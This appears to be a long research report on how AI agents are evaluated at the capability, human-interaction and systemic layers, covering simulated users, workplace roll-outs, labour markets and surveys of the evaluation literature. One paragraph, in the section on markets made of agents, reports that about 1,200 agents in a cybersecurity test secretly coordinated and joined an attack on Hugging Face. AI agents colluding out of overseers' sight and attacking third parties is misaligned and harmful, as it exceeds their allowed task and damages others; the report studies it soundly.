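According to the 2023 DeepMind proposal, evaluation at the human interaction layer always needs human participants. Many agent benchmarks instead simulate users with language models, which are cheap and which testers can control closely. In a banking test from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer can wait until the agent has frozen all three debit cards and then mention that one has turned up in a jacket pocket, and every agent that gets that far hears the same thing.

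Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well simulated users stand in for people. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The same agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated users.

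The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. They tended to give all their details at once, stay polite and accept the agent's errors without complaint. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's, one of the simulators. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and one model resembled the people in the study less overall when the researchers instructed it to behave more like them.

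People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check. They rated 71 percent of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33 percent of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may still have been right in some of these cases, because a customer may be delighted with a refund that breaks the shop's rules. But the disagreement means the benchmark score is a poor measure of whether customers think they got what they wanted.

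*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of simulated users on an agent's score varies, so testers can't correct an inflated score by subtracting a fixed amount. Replacing one simulated user with another changed the same agent's success rate on retail tasks from 67 to 76 percent. The agent's results with real people also varied between groups. In the United States, it succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. A single simulated customer can't represent both groups, and an average score would hide the difference between them.

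Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks, but this finding is less certain. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five runs with simulated users, it succeeded 31 percent of the time with American participants. However, an agent that can complete a task 20 percent of the time has a 33 percent chance of failing it five times in a row. The agent may have failed some of these tasks in all five runs by chance, in which case it would have done better on a second try with simulated users too.

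So far, the evidence supports the 2023 proposal's position, at least for customer service. That position is partly true by definition, since a test without people can't observe effects on people. Simulations could still make most human studies unnecessary if they predicted those effects well enough, but current ones don't. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents' ranking holds. This seems a sensible way to divide the work.

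### Scoring effects on people without any people

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, came out in October 2026 and takes simulation further. It aims to measure whether AI models support or undermine human well-being. The researchers turned findings from research and expert judgement into 809 metrics, such as whether a model helps a student reason towards an answer or just supplies it. Ten models then held 48,540 conversations with simulated users, and another language model scored the conversations.

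The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7 percent of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1 percent. They did worst at supporting learning and skills, where they avoided the undesirable behaviours only 16.3 percent of the time. The models differed more in avoiding undesirable behaviours (a spread of 38.6 percentage points) than in showing desirable ones (15.9 points).

Human experts reviewed some of the scores, and their majority view agreed with the automated judge in 83.3 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, which means agreement was about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. That is good enough for comparing models over hundreds of metrics, but less so for any one metric, since the total works out to six conversations per metric for each model.

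The experts confirmed that the judge could usually recognise a behaviour, but not that the behaviour affects people as expected, because the conversations involved nobody who could learn less or become dependent. ImpactBench is therefore a capability test under the definitions in the 2023 proposal. The evidence linking each metric to human outcomes comes from earlier research, which may have studied other systems and other people.

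ImpactBench is still useful because a developer could run it on every new version of a model and use the worst results to choose what to study with people. If a model nearly always gives students the answer, a trial could assign some students to that model and others to one that gives hints, then compare how much each group remembers a month later. The trial would also test ImpactBench's learning score. If both groups remembered the same amount, a better score would be weaker evidence that a model helps students learn.

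### Why there are so few good studies

Human studies are expensive, and small ones give imprecise estimates. The 16 developers in METR's first trial worked for about 490 hours in total. At $150 an hour, their pay comes to roughly $74,000, not counting the researchers' time. If six of 12 participants in a study catch an error, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 21 to 79 percent.

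Planting errors lets a tester run a much smaller study. If 3 percent of agent A's purchases are wrong and 1.6 percent of agent B's are, a tester who waits for mistakes to happen naturally needs about 1,800 proposals from each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the tester showed people only mistakes, about 25 per agent would be enough to distinguish a 60 percent approval rate from a 20 percent one. But people who saw only mistakes would soon stop trusting the agent, so the tester has to mix in correct proposals, and the more realistic the mixture, the longer the study takes.

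Researchers can also inspect agents for problems themselves, which is cheaper than running a study with users. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, drew 14 principles from 106 papers and used them to inspect nine agent systems. An expert can notice during an inspection that an agent has no clear stop button, but it takes a study with users to find out whether they would press one in time.

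Participants often don't represent the public. Those in the Python study were between 19 and 35, and the first Magentic-UI study recruited only technology workers. That study also lasted only an hour, which is too short to show whether people would stop checking the agent's work after weeks of good results.

Developers have usually replaced the models tested in a study by the time its results appear. Seshadri and colleagues published a study in January 2026 that used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the agent. They had considered another model from the original benchmark, but its developer had retired it. Venkatesh's 2026 paper used conversations held with GPT-4o-mini in autumn 2024.

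Some findings go out of date faster than others. A success rate or a time saving applies to a particular agent, and a new model can change it quickly. People's habit of trusting a passed check probably changes more slowly, so a developer might reasonably plan for it before running a new study. The rate at which users approve an agent's mistakes falls in between, because it depends on both the user and how convincing the mistakes are. A developer could at least see whether that rate was rising by repeating the study for each major release with the same tasks and similar participants.

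## How can an agent's effects on workplaces, markets and institutions be measured?

Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and each has a 10 percent chance of getting one. An agent that writes better applications raises the first user's chance to 20 percent. If all 100 applicants use the agent, each person's chance returns to 10 percent, because there are still only 10 jobs.

### Why individual results may not add up

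The table shows the cases in between, assuming an applicant with the agent is always twice as likely to get a job as one without it.

| Applicants using the agent | Chance with the agent | Chance without it | People hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 50 of 100 | 13% | 7% | 10 |
| 99 of 100 | 10% | 5% | 10 |
| 100 of 100 | 10% | – | 10 |

A researcher who gave the agent to 50 applicants at random would find that they were twice as likely to be hired as the other 50. The agent did help those who had it, but it also lowered the other applicants' chances from 10 to 7 percent. Statisticians call this interference, because giving the agent to one participant changes the result for another. The trial correctly measures the advantage that applicants with the agent have over those without it. But someone deciding whether everyone should have the agent needs to know its effect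 on total hiring, which is zero in this example.

Users can't discover this from their own experience. If 99 people have the agent and one doesn't, that person has a 5 percent chance, so each user is right to think that giving it up would halve their chances.

In a real labour market, an agent that matched people to jobs better might lead employers to fill an eleventh vacancy that they would otherwise have left open, raising everyone's chance to 11 percent. But this gain of one percentage point from universal use would be far less than the first user's ten. Universal use could also create new problems. If each applicant sent 50 applications instead of five, employers would have ten times as many to read, and some might start hiring through personal contacts instead. A study that followed only applicants would miss this change in hiring.

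Interference matters a great deal for agents that bid, apply, negotiate or advertise. It matters less when participants aren't competing, as in METR's trials, where one developer's speed probably had little effect on another's.

### Randomising whole firms or regions

One solution is to randomise whole groups, each large enough that its members compete only with each other. With 20 towns like the one above, a researcher could give the agent to every applicant in ten towns and to nobody in the other ten. About ten people would get jobs in each town, with or without the agent, and the researcher would correctly conclude that it had not increased hiring. The researcher could also compare how long vacancies stayed open and how many applications employers had to read. Giving the agent to half the applicants in some additional towns would show how much its users gain at other people's expense.

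This design needs many more participants. People in the same town share an economy, so their results tend to be similar, and each extra person adds less information. If m is the number of people per group and ρ the correlation between their results, the sample has to be larger by a factor of:

- 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 100 people per town and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the 2,000 applicants in the 20 towns would provide about as much information as 336 people randomised individually. Persuading 20 towns to take part is also much harder than recruiting 336 people.

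The right group to randomise depends on the effect being measured. Randomising whole firms can reveal effects on colleagues, such as extra checking for the people who review an agent's work. But if firms with the agent win contracts from firms without it, comparing them will exaggerate the benefit to the industry, just as the trial of 50 applicants did. Randomising regions avoids this problem if most customers buy locally. Software and remote work are sold worldwide, so even the largest region may be too small.

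### A staged roll-out at one company

In a staged roll-out, researchers compare people or organisations that already have the agent with those still waiting for it. Ideally, the researchers choose the order at random. Organisations may accept this design more readily than a trial in which half of them go without, because everyone gets the agent eventually.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a roll-out in which developers chose when to start. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review before merging them into the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

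Early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues, so directly comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then adjusted for the change over the same period among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect would be 1.3 ÷ 1.1, or an increase of about 18 percent. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Flat trends before adoption support this assumption but can't prove it.

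Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The main estimate, which compares developers within the same months, is that AI adoption raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use reached in April.

The gap between 1.46 and 2.09 arises partly because the comparison leaves out anything that helped the whole company in the same month, including AI systems that reviewed everybody's code. He and colleagues put AI's total effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times, depending on how much of the shared increase was due to AI. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two methods designed for staggered adoption estimated average gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent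 level. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't split their work into smaller pieces to raise the number of pull requests, their official target. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. This is good evidence that the developers produced more code, but it doesn't show how much the code was worth.

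The roll-out also changed the company's review process, which a trial of individual developers could easily have missed. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

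The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals are a crude measure of quality, and code review also spreads knowledge of the product among colleagues. If fewer people understand the code, the company may not notice until something breaks that the agents can't fix, and nobody has measured whether this will happen.

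The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper limit than an industry average. The estimated gain was 12 percent, and not statistically significant, in code collections created before 2022, compared with 44 percent in newer ones.

### From more code to more software

Pull requests are an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the effects of AI further along the production process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. It covers tools that complete code as a developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take on a whole task alone.

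By 2026, so many people were using AI privately that a developer with no recorded use might still have been using it. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. But anything else that changed during that year could look like an effect of AI. To check whether the method produced false effects, they repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI.

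The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| Stage of production | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
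| Projects | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180 percent, while releases rose by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further work, much of it human. If output at one stage grows by a factor A and the human work at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by:

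- [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one, and ρ reflects how easily extra output from the earlier stage can replace human work. The estimates imply that ρ is −3, which means human work is hard to replace. If θ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the amount of code would raise output at the next stage by 21 percent. Even an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26 percent, because people still have to decide what to build, check the code and prepare it for users.

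The weak-link model helps explain how pull requests could double at one company while releases rose by only 30 percent among GitHub developers. The two studies found broadly similar increases in pull requests, 2.5 times in one and up to 2.09 times in the other, but they differed in what else they measured. He et al. did not count releases, but they found the kind of bottleneck the model predicts, with twice as much work for each reviewer. The company eased it by having software do more of the reviewing.

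The comparison is approximate. A company that runs its product online can deliver a change to customers soon after merging it, while a GitHub project might package a new version only twice a year, so a merged pull request at the company is closer to a finished product. Releases also vary in size. If each release now contains more improvements, a 30 percent rise in their number understates the growth in useful software.

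Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the additional software. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play and very little on SourceForge, an older download site. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four sites, and a growing share of new applications failed to attract even a modest audience.

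People may have limited time to try new applications, just as the number of jobs is limited in the opening example. An agent could then help one developer launch a successful application without increasing the total use of new applications. The new applications might also be worse, or good ones might need more than three months to attract users. The data don't show which of these explanations apply. They also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

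### What usage records and payrolls can show

AI developers have detailed records of what people ask their products to do. Anthropic (2026) described a method in which Claude answers a fixed set of questions about anonymised conversations, such as how complex the task was, how much freedom the user gave the model and whether the model succeeded. The company publishes the results in its Economic Index.

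For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) also classified what each conversation produced. Writing a blog post or article typically took 13 exchanges with Claude in the company's chat and office products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. This suggests people delegate more when they use an agent, although those who choose Claude Code for writing may differ from those who choose a chat window.

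Usage records show what people do with a product, but usually not what happens afterwards. Anthropic assigns each conversation to an occupation according to the task, without knowing the user's job. A conversation about a contract could come from a lawyer or from someone who decided not to hire one, which would have opposite implications for lawyers' employment. In conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations, both Claude and the user contributed more. Anthropic interprets this as closer to helping workers than to replacing them, but a heavily involved worker might now be doing a job that used to require two people.

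Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. This forecast comes from an unusual group, since about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4 percent of jobs in the United States. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, but their optimism does not show that delegation improves either one.

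Payroll data record whether people have jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. However, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed occupations. This gap had widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025, and they found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

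The 19 percent is a difference between two groups, and it doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed group grew from 100 to 110, a 19 percent gap would put the exposed group at about 89. Interference between the groups can also widen the gap. If each group starts with 100 young workers, and ten people who would have become programmers become electricians instead, the groups then have 90 and 110 workers. That is a gap of 18 percent, although the total number of jobs hasn't changed. The ten people may still be worse off as electricians, but they aren't unemployed.

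The cause is also uncertain. In a research note, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes AI's effect on employment as "a subject of active debate". Some evidence points to rising sector-level employment, while a study by Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. Statistically adjusted data suggest that some of the declines may have begun before then. Higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom could also affect young programmers more than young electricians.

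The lab's dashboard, which largely follows Brynjolfsson and colleagues' method, classifies occupations by estimates of how much language models could affect their tasks. It therefore combines measured employment with predicted exposure, and a company in an exposed industry might not use AI at all. Linking payrolls to records of which employers had adopted agents, and when, would make the test much stronger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues were able to do something similar for output because one company gave them records of both output and AI adoption.

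### Markets made of agents

Researchers can use simulation to compare the same market when no one, some people or everyone has an agent, which they can't do in a trial of individuals.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the largest experiments, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 represented businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer's agent received a request for particular dishes and features, such as outdoor seating. It could search for restaurants, question their agents, receive offers and pay for one.

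The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's gain, which was the meal's value minus the price paid. A meal was worth twice its average price if it met all the customer's requirements and nothing otherwise. If the average price was $11, a customer who paid $10 gained $12 when the meal met every requirement, but lost $10 when the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating they wanted. The researchers could then compare the total gain across all customers with the best possible result.

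When the search system gave each agent the three best matches, some models came close to that best result. They did worse with an ordinary text search, and worse still with longer lists of results. Increasing the list from three businesses to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed.

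All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. In a real market, this could lead restaurants to spend money on answering quickly rather than on better food or lower prices. A test of one agent buying one meal might record a satisfactory purchase without revealing the problem.

The simulation measured the bias in those models' behavior, but the effect on restaurants is a forecast. The models are now out of date, and the researchers suspect that the harm from longer lists came partly from their own design. Real businesses would change their prices and tactics, and customers could stop using an agent that kept buying bad meals. The score also counts only customers' gains, so it can't show whether the market is good for businesses or their workers.

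Agents can also trade for real people on a small scale. Anthropic's *Economic Research* page describes Project Deal, a marketplace for staff in its San Francisco office in which Claude bought, sold and negotiated on their behalf. A market like this includes people's real preferences rather than ones invented for a test. But a trial in one office can't show what would happen to prices or jobs if agents handled most of a city's trade.

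Agents may also interact when nobody has designed a market for them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

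Testing each of those agents separately, even thousands of times, would not have shown what they could do as a group. A developer can test group behavior by running many agents together in a sealed environment, varying how many there are and what they share. But the developer still has to guess which other agents its own will meet after release, and which companies they will come from.

### Tracing an effect to its cause

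Researchers can seldom trace a change in a workplace or market to one AI model or company. He and colleagues had unusually good records, but these did not show which model each software developer was using. New models arrived while people were gaining experience with the tools, and after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 only 36 developers were still working without AI. The researchers found no clear additional gain for AI users after any release, but they could not rule one out. Demirer and colleagues' estimates for agents combine products from several companies, and the payroll study doesn't identify any product.

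A randomised trial of one company's agent would help, but its result would depend on what the comparison firms were using. Suppose 20 firms get agent A and another 20 carry on as before. If most of the second group already use an equally good agent from a competitor, the trial will show almost no effect, even if agents in general have transformed the work. That result would help a firm choose between products, but it would be a poor guide to how agents are affecting the industry.

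The same problem makes it hard to assign responsibility for harm. If three companies' agents together reduce entry-level hiring by 10 percent, and customers can easily switch between them, withdrawing any one agent might not restore any of those jobs. Each company could then truthfully say that its own agent had not changed total hiring.

Weidinger and colleagues suggest looking for natural experiments, such as a change in policy that leads some places to adopt a technology before others for reasons unrelated to their economies. Researchers can use such events to separate the effects of AI from those of other causes, but they can't create these events when they need them. They also have to assume that the policy affected the outcome only through the technology.

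The evidence also arrives late. The company that He and colleagues studied approached its target only in the tenth month, so a three-month trial would have missed much of the increase. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap in young people's employment almost three years after ChatGPT came out.

An effect may be hard to reverse by the time researchers have measured it. In April 2026, about 90 percent of the software company's pull requests were labeled as AI-authored, and the company had rebuilt its review process around automated reviewers. If a later study found that this had damaged the product, the company would need to find and train many more human reviewers before it could return to its earlier process.

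Some measures give earlier warning. A company can track changes per reviewer each week, and a job site can track applications per vacancy, long before either could detect a fall in quality or employment. The Stanford lab's dashboard similarly aims to provide continuing data on employment. Finding out whether agents caused a rise in any of these numbers still requires a comparison group.

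## How common are evaluations beyond the capability layer?

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed published methods for evaluating the safety of generative AI. Only about one in seven of the methods they found covered more than the AI system itself. They placed 85.6 percent in the capability layer, 9.1 percent in the human interaction layer and 5.3 percent in the systemic impact layer.

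Researchers have since counted papers about agents and looked at what developers disclose. Their results mostly support the same conclusion, but they counted different things, and some of the counts have serious flaws.

### DeepMind's count of methods

Much the same team later published a peer-reviewed version, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). It covers more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. The team searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and the technical documents of well-known models, and invited other researchers to send in evaluations. An evaluation could be a dataset with a metric, or a method such as red teaming or a user study, but it qualified only if someone had published results from applying it to a generative AI system. The team then used the 2023 definitions to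 assign each evaluation to a layer.

They again found few evaluations of how people interact with AI systems or of wider effects. Such evaluations were more common for socioeconomic and environmental harms, and for harms to people's autonomy, than for most others. But 95 of the evaluations dealt with toxic language and the misrepresentation of social groups, so this one area strongly influences the overall percentages.

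Both counts cover published methods for generative AI that the researchers knew about. They don't single out agents or measure how often anyone runs each test. A benchmark that every developer runs on every new model counts once, and so does an experiment that one university ran on 40 people. Capability tests probably make up far more than 85.6 percent of the tests that people run, because they are easy to repeat. On 4 June 2026, the database behind *Evaluation Cards* (2026) held 101,955 results from 635 benchmarks, or about 160 per benchmark.

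The counts have other weaknesses. Rauh and colleagues searched only for publications in English, and many of the people who proposed the layers also helped decide which layer each evaluation belonged to. Rauh and colleagues also required a test on generative AI, which excluded decades of research on how people use other automated systems. Some of that research could help an evaluator predict whether users will rely too much on an agent.

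### Counts of papers about agents

Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, looked specifically at agents. They screened 138 academic and industry papers published between January 2023 and April 2025, and kept 84. They then recorded which of four kinds of measure each of the 84 papers used.

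| Kind of measure | Examples | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Task success, speed | 83% |
| Safety and governance | Failure rates, resistance to attack, legal compliance | 53% |
| Human-centred | Trust, ease of use, satisfaction | 30% |
| Economic | Time or money saved | 30% |

Only 15 percent of the papers used both technical and human-centred measures, and 5 percent measured anything over time.

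These categories don't match DeepMind's layers. A paper needs only one measure of a given kind to be counted in that category, so one with 500 benchmark tasks and a single question about user satisfaction counts as both technical and human-centred. A paper also counts as human-centred if a language model took the user's place and supplied the ratings. Language models are a poor substitute for users, since Zhou and colleagues found that the ones they examined often gave more favourable ratings than people did. The share of papers that studied real users is therefore at most 30 percent and may be much lower. The economic measures may also come from simulations, so they don't necessarily show what happens in a real workplace.

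Fifteen percent of papers use both technical and human-centred measures, fewer than the 25 percent or so (0.83 × 0.30) expected if the two were unrelated. This suggests that researchers who test agents' performance and researchers who study users mostly write separate papers. To find out whether agents with better scores also serve people better, researchers need to measure both for the same agents.

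However, some of the figures that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report don't fit together. They give the share of papers with technical measures as 96 percent in academia, 87 percent in industry and 83 percent overall. If every paper belonged to one of these two groups, the overall share would lie between 87 and 96 percent. The human-centred figures have the same problem, with 34 percent for academia, 57 percent for industry and 30 percent overall. Perhaps some papers belonged to neither group, or the team calculated the figures from different sets of papers. Either way, the comparison between academia and industry is unreliable, and the overall percentages are best treated as rough.

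Even in research on agents for social good, few papers rely mainly on user or field studies. Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026), in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, surveyed 112 papers from 2015 to 2026 on agents for purposes such as health care, disaster response and public policy, and classified each by its main type of evaluation. They counted 36 conceptual studies, 30 simulations, 12 benchmark tests, 11 user studies and 5 field studies. The rest were literature reviews or used a mixture of methods.

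User and field studies made up 14 percent of the papers, almost the same as the combined share for DeepMind's two outer layers. But benchmarks made up only 11 percent, and many of the papers described an idea without testing it. Without the conceptual studies, reviews and mixed designs, 58 papers remain, and 28 percent of those are user and field studies.

The labels are also uncertain. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, labelled the papers from their titles and abstracts, so they could have missed a user study that appeared only in the main text. One researcher labelled 50 papers independently, but the final labels for the other 62 came from a model. The survey also includes older kinds of agent that don't use language models.

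*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) is a larger survey, covering 262 papers made public between January 2019 and March 2026. It classed 105 of them as concerned with agents' behaviour and only 14, or 5 percent, with whether an agent remains valid over time. The other categories were safety, regulation and multi-agent systems. No category covered effects on users, so the totals can't show how many papers studied people. One reviewer did all the screening, and about half of the records came from a single engineering database.

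There are also far more agent benchmarks than any of these samples suggests. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues used a language model to help analyse 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks. No benchmark met all six of their criteria for use in government, which include realistic tasks and reporting on cost and fairness. They looked only at benchmarks, so their results are evidence of gaps within the capability layer but don't show how many user studies exist.

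### What developers publish and what they keep private

Counts of research papers may miss much of what companies do. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. They relied on public sources and gave the companies a chance to correct mistakes. Eight of the items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the team found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The developers of 25 of the agents had disclosed no internal safety results. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, had also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety.

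Staufer and colleagues did not sort evaluations by layer, so their figures can't show how much developers neglect users in particular. Developers had published capability benchmark results for only nine of the 30 agents. The companies behind the other 21 presumably checked whether their products worked, so a missing result is weak evidence that nobody ran the test. Staufer and colleagues also recorded only information specific to each agent and left out tests of the underlying model. The index stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't cover the agent tests in 2026 system cards.

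*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outside the companies. It scored the reports on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Scores ranged from 0, for no mention of the subject, to 3, for enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

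That gap probably exaggerates the difference in effort. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies on each of the seven subjects, so those studies were likely to cover the subject in detail, while a developer's report got a zero for every subject it left out. More importantly, the team excluded evaluations of effects on people and society because these depend on how someone deploys a model, so the study doesn't measure how common such evaluations are, despite its title.

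Their interviews with ten representatives of model developers suggest two reasons for the gaps. One interviewee said that companies did not want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation. A missing report may therefore mean that a company kept its measurements private or that it never made any, and a count of published reports can't distinguish between the two.

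Companies can rely much less on benchmarks than research papers do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or in a pilot for *Measuring Agents in Production*, and surveyed other practitioners, between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product. Some worked in regulated fields with no public data to build a benchmark from, and others customised the agent so heavily for each client that a standard test made little sense.

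Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74 percent used human checks. Much of this checking consists of an expert deciding whether the agent's output is correct, which in DeepMind's terms is evidence about capability rather than about effects on people. A/B tests involve real users, but they can reveal over-reliance only if the team looks for it.

The sample is small, and most participants came through the researchers' contacts and events for people who build agents, so it can't establish how common these practices are across the industry. But it shows that some companies have evidence about users that wouldn't appear in any survey of publications.

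Literature surveys can also miss published studies that use different terms. Someone searching for "agent evaluation" could easily overlook a paper about programmers' productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) reviews 45 papers on AI coding assistants and developers' productivity. The most common methods were surveys of developers and experiments, and the number of participants ranged from five to 88,022. But only six of the papers were long-term studies.

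### How much a low count proves

Judging by these counts, most published evaluations very likely examine only the AI system. Perhaps a tenth to a third study people, depending on what one counts. Studies that follow anything over time are rarer, at about one in 20 in the two surveys of agent papers that looked for them. The teams used different searches and coding rules, so their broad agreement is some evidence for this pattern. But they all relied on published work, and several were arguing for broader evaluation. None sorted agent evaluations into DeepMind's three layers, so there is no good estimate of each layer's share for agents.

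Even a perfect count would not show whether researchers are doing too little. The study of one software company's AI roll-out found a fall in human code review that coding benchmarks could not have shown. In a survey of papers, that study counts as one entry, the same as a small benchmark that a student put together in a week. A few good field trials might therefore be more useful than hundreds of benchmarks to a company deciding how to use agents.

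A high count could be just as misleading. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people rely on AI advice, found that about a third of them used a simulated AI system instead of a real one. Most of the studies also recruited novices. Twenty more studies like these would raise the share of research that involves people, but they might provide little evidence about how an experienced accountant works with an agent.

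The percentage of user studies can also fall while their number grows. Suppose there are 170 capability tests, 18 user studies and 12 studies of wider effects, roughly the proportions that DeepMind found. If these grow to 1,000, 60 and 40, the number of user studies more than triples, but their share drops from 9 percent to about 5 percent. Benchmarks take little effort to make, so this could easily happen without anyone neglecting users. The right proportion also depends on the harm, since testers can detect some kinds without studying users.

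Finding no evaluations is more informative than finding a small percentage. Rauh and colleagues say that the number of evaluations isn't enough to judge whether researchers have covered a risk, but that finding none means evaluators have no ready-made tool for it. In 2023 they found only four evaluations of generated audio and none of generated video, so a company about to release a video generator would have had to design its own evaluations.

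A more useful survey of agents would start with a list of harms and look for at least one suitable study of each. For example, if nobody had studied whether users notice when a shopping agent buys the wrong item, one good experiment would fill a gap that another 50 benchmarks would leave open, even though it would barely change the percentages.

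## Has any AI system been evaluated at all three layers?

Probably not, at least in public. Several projects come close, but some leave out a layer and others never bring their evidence together.

### A standard with three parts

A full three-layer evaluation should meet three conditions:

- it studies one version of one system throughout;
- it produces evidence at each layer, covering the system alone, the people who use it, and the institutions or markets around them;
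- someone publishes a judgement that uses all of this evidence, for example on whether to release the system or how to restrict it.

The version matters because a new one can make different mistakes, which users may catch more or less often. But this condition would be almost impossible to meet if applied strictly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, while the software company that told its engineers to double their output took ten months to approach its target. A fairer standard would accept older evidence if the developer showed that it still applied, for example by repeating a small part of a user study with the new version.

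Anthropic already reasons this way about catastrophic risks. It had rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as very low. Alignment risk is roughly the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies, so Anthropic gave it the same rating.

The published judgement matters because Weidinger and colleagues defined an evaluation in 2023 as ending with someone judging the results, so measurements alone don't count as one.

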